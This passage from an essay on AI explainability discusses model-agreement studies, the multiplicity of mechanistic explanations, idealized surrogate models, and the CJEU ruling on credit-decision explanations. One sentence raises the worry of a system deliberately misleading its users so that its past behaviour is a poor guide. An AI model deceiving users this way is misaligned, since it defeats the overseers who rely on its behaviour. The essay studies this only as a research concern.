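They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. For each pair of models they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line relation to the other's. For the open models they could also compare attention and the change in the final internal state after each deletion. The table gives the medians of r² over pairs of models.

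| Quantity compared | Open with open | Open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Attention (mean) | 0.904 | Hidden |
| Size of the change in the final state | 0.843 | Hidden |
| Alignment of that change with the answer | 0.201 | Hidden |

The models agreed more on the answers than on which sentences mattered. When the researchers deleted single words, the median agreement on effects across all eleven models fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement on the answers stayed at about 0.72. Attention was very similar across the open models, but it barely predicted how a deletion would affect a closed model (median r² of about 0.001). Two models can therefore be similar by a common measure of their internal workings and still respond differently to the same edit.

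Measurement noise can't account for the low agreement on effects, because repeated measurements put the ceiling at 0.913 or more. The comparison with agreement on answers is less secure. Two competent models will both score true statements high and false ones low, which raises r² even if they agree on little else. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", agreement was 0.498 on the answers and 0.428 on the effects of deletions. Among those whose correct answer is "false", it was 0.407 on the answers and 0.429 on the effects. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models got right, the models agreed more on the effects than on the answers.

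An open model can also be a good stand-in for a closed model on some prompts and a poor one on others. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the two models had the same most influential sentence in 82% of cases. Picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and picking one by word overlap matched it 63% of the time. On the other prompts, the two models had the same most influential sentence in 47% of cases.

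Outsiders can test closed models for output agreement and for agreement under input edits, but not under internal edits. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they give users no probabilities. Even with the open models, the researchers only edited the prompts and observed how the internal states changed. They did not overwrite those states, though they mention doing so as a natural extension.

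### Several mechanisms for one network

Full access to a model's internals does not guarantee a single answer about how the model works. The mismatch model for card payments flags a payment if either the card or the shop is foreign but not both, a function called XOR. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one of the two is foreign and whether both are, and flags the payment if only the first is true. Another checks for a foreign card at a domestic shop and for a domestic card at a foreign shop, and flags the payment if it finds either. The two algorithms have different inner variables but always give the same output.

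Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They chose such a small network so that they could search it almost exhaustively, and they searched in two ways:

- They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR correctly with everything else removed, and then for logical operations that fit the neurons in each circuit. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations.
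- They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, and both algorithms had some.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

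The circuit results are less troubling than they look. A circuit qualifies if it gives the right outputs on its own. This tests only the outputs of part of a network, and many parts of a network with spare neurons may pass. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but both locations can be correct because a network can carry an intermediate result through two successive layers.

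The 159 alignments are a more serious problem because they passed the interchange test perfectly even though they did not all involve the same algorithm. In Craver's terms, the test could not distinguish how the network actually works from how it possibly works.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not identify a unique explanation, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an explanation. Another is to use a stricter test than IIA, which examines only the parts of the network included in the alignment. The stricter test would require an explanation to account for all internal states, or to show that the ones it leaves out make no difference. This seems the most promising reply, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one explanation.

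One can also accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. That may be all an engineer needs, but someone who takes this view can no longer claim to have found the model's own reasoning process. Méloux and colleagues note that their results come from very small networks and may not hold for large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

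### Any algorithm for any network

An alignment need not assign each variable to particular neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activity of a whole layer and then look for the variables in the transformed activity. A program can learn a transformation that makes the IIA as high as possible. Most studies allow only linear transformations, which for this purpose are essentially rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

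Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test becomes trivial. If a network solves a task, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for that task will pass as an abstraction of the network when tested with interchange interventions. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs leave different internal states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then, in effect, identify the inputs behind the current state and replace that state with one that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. Similarly, someone free to choose a key as long as the text can "decode" the text into any message of the same length.

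They also trained such transformations. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With a complex non-linear transformation, the IIA was 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

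With a linear transformation, the IIA of the largest model roughly followed its performance and came close to 100% only after full training. This suggests that restricted alignments do measure something about the network. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. There is also evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear search could miss.

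The theorem's force is limited because it proves only that a suitable transformation exists, not that one could learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases. When the researchers tested the mango task with names that had not occurred in training, the IIA was low. An alignment that works only for the names it was trained on is unlikely to be the model's own mechanism, so researchers should test alignments on inputs of a different kind from the training data. This check is useful but incomplete, since some of the complex transformations did work on new test data of the same kind as the training data.

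The assumptions can also fail. Suppose the arithmetic program computes a + b and |a − b|, then discards the original numbers. The inputs (3, 5) and (5, 3) now both give 8 and 2, so the program no longer records which number was greater, and no transformation of these values, however complicated, could recover the comparing algorithm's inner variable. Unrestricted causal abstraction can therefore still rule out an algorithm that needs information the model has discarded. But Sutter and colleagues argue that language models with random initial weights almost certainly keep all information about their inputs, at least if one ignores rounding.

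### What a mechanistic explanation would have to be

Some researchers think that a network has one correct explanation and that their task is to extract it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, an idealized account of the model's behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that

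s<sub>i</sub> ≈ x<sub>i</sub> for every layer i

where x<sub>i</sub> is the model's activity in layer i on the relevant inputs and s<sub>i</sub> is the activity that the explanation predicts. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the neural network itself, not about the software around it, such as a chatbot's search tool.
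- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a continuous chain from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is a law that covers a hot metal rod, but "its atoms vibrate more and move further apart" describes the mechanism.
- **Falsifiable.** Some test could prove it wrong.

The formula alone does not require an explanation to agree with the model when someone edits the model's internals. It compares activity only on ordinary inputs, and an explanation could predict that activity from something that merely accompanies its cause, as the default rule does with postcodes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly close this gap by setting conditions for when an activity pattern represents a property, such as "the text is in French". The pattern represents the property only if it carries information about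 it, removing that information worsens the model's performance, and copying the pattern into the model as it processes an English text makes the model more likely to treat the text as French.

Their argument that researchers can find the ur-explanation resembles a well-known argument for believing scientific theories. If a theory makes many accurate new predictions, it would be a miracle if it were nowhere near the truth. Similarly, they say, an explanation that accurately predicts the activity in each successive layer is probably close to the ur-explanation. They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique.

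The XOR results count against this argument, because when thousands of incompatible explanations pass the same tests, passing is weak evidence for any one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that their standard is stricter, since it covers the activity in every layer, not just the parts an explanation mentions. They suggest that one published account of a small network for modular arithmetic (the kind used to add hours on a clock) may meet this standard. They acknowledge that some other explanations match the model less well layer by layer, and that replacing part of the model with them noticeably changes its performance.

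High faithfulness would not be enough either. A record of every multiplication a network performs on an input is perfectly faithful, and it even proves what the network outputs for that input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and say it is usually not a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

They intend their four conditions to define a field of research and say explicitly that other kinds of interpretability can be valuable, so the conditions don't imply that every global explanation must describe a mechanism. The conditions also exclude some explanations that people need. Many products combine a language model with tools or other models, and an account of the network alone may not explain what the whole system does.

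### Whether people who use the outputs need the workings

Someone who only uses a model's outputs could object that the model's workings are irrelevant to her. The two programs return the same number for every pair, and nobody will overwrite a variable while they run. A loan applicant is in the same position, since the lender's decisions depend only on the model's input-output function. On this view, a complete account of that function leaves nothing for users to learn.

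The objection is correct about a completely known function, but people usually know a model's outputs only for the inputs they have tested and have to guess the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the input space is too large for an explanation to list every case, so an account based only on behaviour must leave out parts of that space or lump different cases together. Such an account may then fail on inputs unlike those tested. They worry especially about a system that might deliberately mislead its users, since its past behaviour would be a poor guide to what it does later.

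The two programs show how knowing the steps can help. Suppose they run on a device that can't store whole numbers above 127. For 100 and 90, the comparing program still returns 100, but the arithmetic program has to store their sum, 190, and fails. Someone who had tried both programs only on numbers below 50 would have found no difference between them, but would know which numbers to try next if they knew that one of the programs adds its inputs.

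A defender of the input-output view can accept this example. On the device, the two programs compute different functions, and the facts about their steps served as evidence about those functions. Evidence for an explanation need not be part of it. A doctor may use a blood test to find out why a patient is tired, but the explanation is the anaemia, not the test. This reply works for people who only receive outputs, but not for an engineer who plans to change the model's internals, because she also needs an explanation of what her edits would do.

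How much faithfulness to require depends on what an explanation claims. "A listed postcode leads to refusal" describes no internal steps, so it only has to be right about what happens when someone edits the postcode. "The program checks which number is greater" does describe a step, so it must also match how the program behaves when someone edits its internal values, even if the reader only cares about the output. Many surrogates could be read as making either kind of claim. A decision tree tests conditions in sequence, and readers may easily assume that the original model tests them too. If the developer has tested only the outputs, the developer should say in the explanation that the order of the conditions describes the tree and not necessarily the model.

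## Whether simplification and the audience belong in the definition

A decision tree used as a surrogate may suggest steps that the original model never takes, and anyone who reads the tree literally will believe something false. Scientists also learn a great deal from models that are false if read literally. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealization. If surrogates are idealizations, it may be wrong to demand that a global explanation be true.

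### Surrogates as idealizations

The usual example of an idealization is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. It leaves out the interactions between molecules. The van der Waals equation includes extra terms for them and is accurate in a wider range of conditions. But the simpler law is often close enough, and a student who learns it understands something new about gases.

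Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses such cases to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. Critics argue that a surrogate offers only "ersatz understanding" because it computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still provides understanding.

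He describes three benefits of idealizations, which also help to distinguish them from mistakes. Idealizations make a model simple enough to grasp. They can signal that a factor is unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, as the gas law does when it sets molecular interaction to zero. They can also remove factors that do matter, so that one pattern stands out. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they make it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

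Fleisher's main example is LIME, a local method, but his argument should apply to any global surrogate with the same benefits. The lender's default rule has only the first benefit, simplicity. It treats the postcode as unimportant when the postcode decides every case, and it doesn't isolate a real pattern of dependence because the model ignores default records. Fleisher concedes that simplicity alone is weak evidence, since simple falsehoods are easy to write. He also defines an explanation as information about causal patterns, so the default rule would not count as an explanation by his definition.

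The surrogate for the second lender's model, "Refuse if there were late payments", is a better candidate. Late payments do affect that model, but the rule leaves out high debt and a recent job. A reader who knows about the omission can treat the rule as an idealization, while one who assumes that the missing features are irrelevant will be misled.

Idealizations can succeed without asserting anything false, so their success doesn't show that an explanation may assert falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interact, but a physicist who uses it claims only that their interactions barely affect the result under certain conditions, which is true. Similarly, if f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the claim that the output is always within 0.01 of x is true, but the claim that every increase in x raises the output is false. A definition can require that a claim of approximation,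 like the first one, be true within its stated margin of error, and still let the analyst draw a straight line to convey it.

This is harder for the bat model, because the factors it leaves out have effects too large for a small margin of error to cover. The true claim is that sharing would spread if nothing else interfered. An explanation of a black box can also make conditional claims like this, but it has to state the condition.

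### When a distortion deceives

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows what methods such as LIME are meant to achieve, not whether they achieve it. Some simplifications in science do harm. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms spread much further. The assumption did not last, because it shifted blame from highways to farms.

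Sullivan's framework has four stages. An evaluator first identifies the purpose of the explanation and second the type of idealization and its justification. Next, the evaluator turns the standards for that type into rules that an experiment can check. Finally, user studies check whether people understand what the explanation is for and where it stops being accurate. An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

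As a working hypothesis, she assumes that explanation methods aim for minimalist idealization, which distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. She offers three possible rules for testing this, where b is the black box and e is the explanatory model:

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: removing features that e treats as irrelevant does not change the output of b.
- Prob: the probability that one of the other rules holds is above a threshold t.

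The default rule fails the map test because its fidelity is only 95%, but it passes the probabilistic version with a threshold of 90%. An analyst could apply the elimination test by replacing each applicant's postcode, which the default rule treats as irrelevant, with that of a randomly chosen applicant. This would change about half of the model's decisions, so the default rule fails. Shuffling default records, which the true rule treats as irrelevant, would change no decisions, so the true rule passes.

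Elimination detects when an explanation leaves out relevant features, but not when it adds irrelevant ones. A rule that mentioned both postcodes and default records would pass because it leaves out neither. The test therefore also needs to require that the explanation contain as few features as possible, which is part of the minimalist ideal.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP probably fail as minimalist idealizations. In one comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers manipulated both methods so that their explanations hid the feature that mattered most. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, so she infers this part of her verdict from known weaknesses.

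Sullivan's criticism of counterfactual explanations is mainly about purpose. "You would have got the loan if you had owed less" can help an applicant understand the decision, or it can advise her on how to get a different one. These aims can conflict. If the applicant's gender made the biggest difference, an account of the decision has to include it, but useful advice has to leave it out because she can't act on it. Advice also depends on how the features affect one another in her life, which Sullivan says most methods do not try to model. Sullivan accepts leaving gender out if the applicant knows that she is getting advice and not the reason for the decision.

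Whether the default rule is useful depends on the purpose. A manager who wants to know how many refusal letters to print can rely on it, because it gives 500 refusals, exactly as many as the model. It doesn't help an applicant who wants to improve her chances, an auditor looking for discrimination by area, or an officer who wants to know why people are refused. Its usefulness to the manager is a poor reason to call it an explanation, because the manager is using it as a forecast, and a forecast doesn't have to identify what the outcome depends on.

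Sullivan suggests that explanation methods might work in combination even if each fails alone. Chemists use two models of bonding with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. Combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals might also make manipulation harder. In one study, attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a rule for weighing explanations that conflict, and several at once can overwhelm people. Sullivan therefore thinks the approach may suit only engineers who are auditing a model.

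### Understanding without truth

Páez thinks simple surrogates don't fit either of the main kinds of idealization. Scientists use one kind temporarily, until better mathematics or faster computers let them restore the missing detail. A surrogate with all its detail restored would be the black box again. The other kind, which Sullivan adopts, keeps only the factors that truly make a difference. Páez argues that surrogates can't meet this standard, because many equally accurate ones use different features and there is no ground truth to decide between them.

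He concludes that surrogates give "non-factive" understanding, which does not require a true representation of the model. People show this understanding by using the model successfully and working out what would happen if the inputs were different. He calls it objectual understanding, meaning a grasp of how the parts of a system fit together, as opposed to knowing why one event occurred.

The claim about ground truth is doubtful. To support it, Páez quotes Letham and colleagues on how many equally good interpretable models a problem can have, but they were writing about models that predict outcomes in the world. He also describes a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial. Using only age and previous failure to appear in court, it did about as well as random forests with 64 features on a dataset of 165,000 cases. A judge could learn from this that two features may be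 enough to make the decision, but not what the forests did with the other 62. A fixed black box has a ground truth about how it uses its features, and an analyst can find it by editing the inputs and running the model.

Páez's test of understanding is also stricter than the term "non-factive" suggests. Suppose a loan officer learns the default rule and applies it correctly to all 1,000 applicants. We can check her answers against the rule or against the lender's model.

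| Question about each applicant | Correct about the rule | Correct about the model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision? | 100% | 95% |
| Would reversing the default record change it? | 100% | 0% |
| Would moving the postcode on or off the list change it? | 100% | 0% |

She can predict the model's decisions but is always wrong about what would change them. Since Páez requires correct what-if reasoning, he should say that she doesn't understand the model. However, the default rule could meet his only two conditions for a helpful surrogate, which are that it approximates the model's performance reasonably well and that user studies confirm people can interpret it.

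A mismatch between a surrogate and its model matters most for the people Páez wants to help. He thinks that people subject to a model's decisions benefit most from a simple surrogate, because it can show them what to change. He also expects it to help examiners check whether the model uses unlawful criteria. Yet he accepts that a surrogate is not guaranteed to use the same features as the model. An applicant or examiner who is given the wrong features is worse off than one who knows she has no explanation. Páez's useful point is that people can understand a model without a true picture of its inner workings. Understanding still requires true beliefs about what the outputs depend on, at least for anyone who intends to act on those beliefs.

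### A theory that must fit every observation

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) avoids claims about inner workings in a more disciplined way. It starts from constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. On this view, a scientific theory should agree with everything people observe, and scientists can accept it without believing its claims about things nobody can observe.

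Applied to a black box, the theory is a surrogate that comes with a record of all observed inputs and outputs, a procedure for revising the surrogate, and documentation that lets outsiders check the work. The surrogate must match the black box on every recorded observation, and its maintainers must revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it.

Müller and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes from seven measurements. Their surrogate consists of boxes. Each box sets a range for up to three measurements and gives one class to every animal inside it. For each new observation, the program works as follows:

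1. It runs LIME to find the measurements that mattered most, up to three, and looks up the boxes for that combination.
2. If the animal falls inside a box with the right class, nothing changes.
3. If it falls outside every box, the program stretches an existing box to include it or creates a new one.
4. If it falls inside a box with the wrong class, the program dissolves that box and redistributes its contents.
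5. If two animals have the same values for the chosen measurements but the network puts them in different classes, the program allows one more measurement and rebuilds the surrogate.

After 4,177 observations and 187 revisions, the surrogate had 20 boxes and matched the network on every observation. The surrogate is compact, but a person can't use the boxes alone. To find out which set of boxes applies to a new animal, the program has to run LIME, which puts 5,000 altered copies of the animal's measurements through the network.

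The proposal requires the surrogate to agree perfectly with the record of the model's behavior, and it requires a commitment to revise the surrogate. It drops the common demands that the surrogate represent the model's reasoning and that it guarantee anything about unrecorded inputs. The surrogate must still belong to an interpretable class of models, but agreement takes precedence over ease of understanding when the two conflict.

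The default rule would very likely fail these requirements, because the chance that 60 randomly chosen applicants include none of the 5% it gets wrong is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%. The analyst also couldn't leave out postcodes, because Müller and colleagues require the record to include all the inputs that the black box uses.

But suppose that, among all the applicants so far, everyone with an earlier default lived in a listed postcode and nobody else did. The default rule and the true rule would then both fit every observation, so requiring agreement with the observations wouldn't help us choose between them. Müller and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend recording additional measurements of the black box, such as LIME's scores. A more direct solution is to run edited files through the model and add the results to the record. Reversing the default record in a single applicant's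 file would be enough to refute the default rule. Constructive empiricism permits such experiments, but an explanation can agree with all past observations without anyone running them.

Müller and colleagues describe their theory as a maintained record, not as an explanation. People can extract explanations from it using separate programs designed for particular questions and users. The record has to fit the model, and an explanation also has to suit the person asking for it.

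### Whether an explanation needs an audience

On a pragmatist view, an explanation answers someone's question, so nothing counts as an explanation without an audience. Fleisher adopts a version of this view from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, in which explanations are acts of communication that convey information about causal patterns to help a particular audience understand. What helps depends on who they are and why they can't follow the model.

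The view explains why different people need different accounts of the same model. An applicant who asks why she was refused usually wants to know what would have got her accepted, while an engineer who asks about the same refusal may want to know whether a fault in the data caused it.

However, there are good reasons to keep the audience out of the definition. If being an explanation depends on the reader, the same decision tree is an explanation when a doctor reads it and stops being one when she hands it to a patient. Readers can also be satisfied with a false account. In the bail experiment, most of the law students who saw a readable surrogate that hid the model's use of race and gender trusted the model. A definition that relies on understanding would also be unclear, because it isn't clear what it means to understand an AI system, a problem Speith et al. call a roadblock for the whole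 field.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call models or explanations interpretable. Fleisher calls a model interpretable for a person if that person can understand it well enough. Zerilli (2022) applies the word only to explanations. His usage makes it natural to say that some explanations are more interpretable than others, and therefore that one that is hard to understand is still an explanation.

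Both sides are partly right, because "explanation" can mean the account itself or the act of explaining something to someone. A proof written in Hungarian is still a proof, but it explains nothing to a person who can't read Hungarian until somebody translates it. Similarly, the audience doesn't affect whether an account of a model is correct, only whether it explains the model to them.

A definition can require that some specified audience be able to use the account to answer questions about the model. The weights of a large network fail this requirement for every human audience, while a short decision tree meets it for doctors even if it doesn't for most patients. Beyond that minimum, intelligibility is a matter of degree. Without a specified audience, a developer could defend any account by imagining a sufficiently brilliant reader.

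Researchers rarely check whether this requirement is met. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of the 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations (31%) included a user study. He lists only eight experiments on how well people understand different kinds of simple model. He therefore declines to say which kinds are simple enough.

How researchers mark the answers matters as much as the number of studies. In the diabetes study, participants did better with the tree than with the rule list, which suggests the tree was easier to follow. But people can follow a surrogate without understanding the original model. The loan officer in the table above would get full marks in a study that compared her answers with the default rule. To measure whether people understand the model, a study has to compare their answers with what the model does and include questions about edited inputs.

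### The refused phone contract

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what an explanation must give the person who receives it. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. One Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria failed to provide this information, and another asked what the company had to do in practice.

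The CJEU answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The description must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to a paragraph of the judgment quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site. According to the site, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the information must relate to the person's own case, including the possible effects of different data.

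The words "actually applied" rule out the default rule, however high its fidelity, because the lender never applied it to anyone. They also cast doubt on more accurate surrogates, since even one that matched every output would not be the procedure that produced the decision. A company might reply that such a surrogate still describes the principles correctly, and the phrase does not specify how closely a description must follow the internal steps. The reference to different data comes close to requiring causal relevance and feature-level detail, because it concerns how a change in someone's data would affect the result.

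The case concerned one customer's rights, so the Court did not set a minimum fidelity or require an account of how the model treats everyone else. A definition of global explanation has to take its coverage requirement from elsewhere. But the Court made accuracy and intelligibility separate duties. An explanation would fail if it were a printout of a neural network's weights, which the customer couldn't follow, or a readable but untrue rule that nobody had applied.
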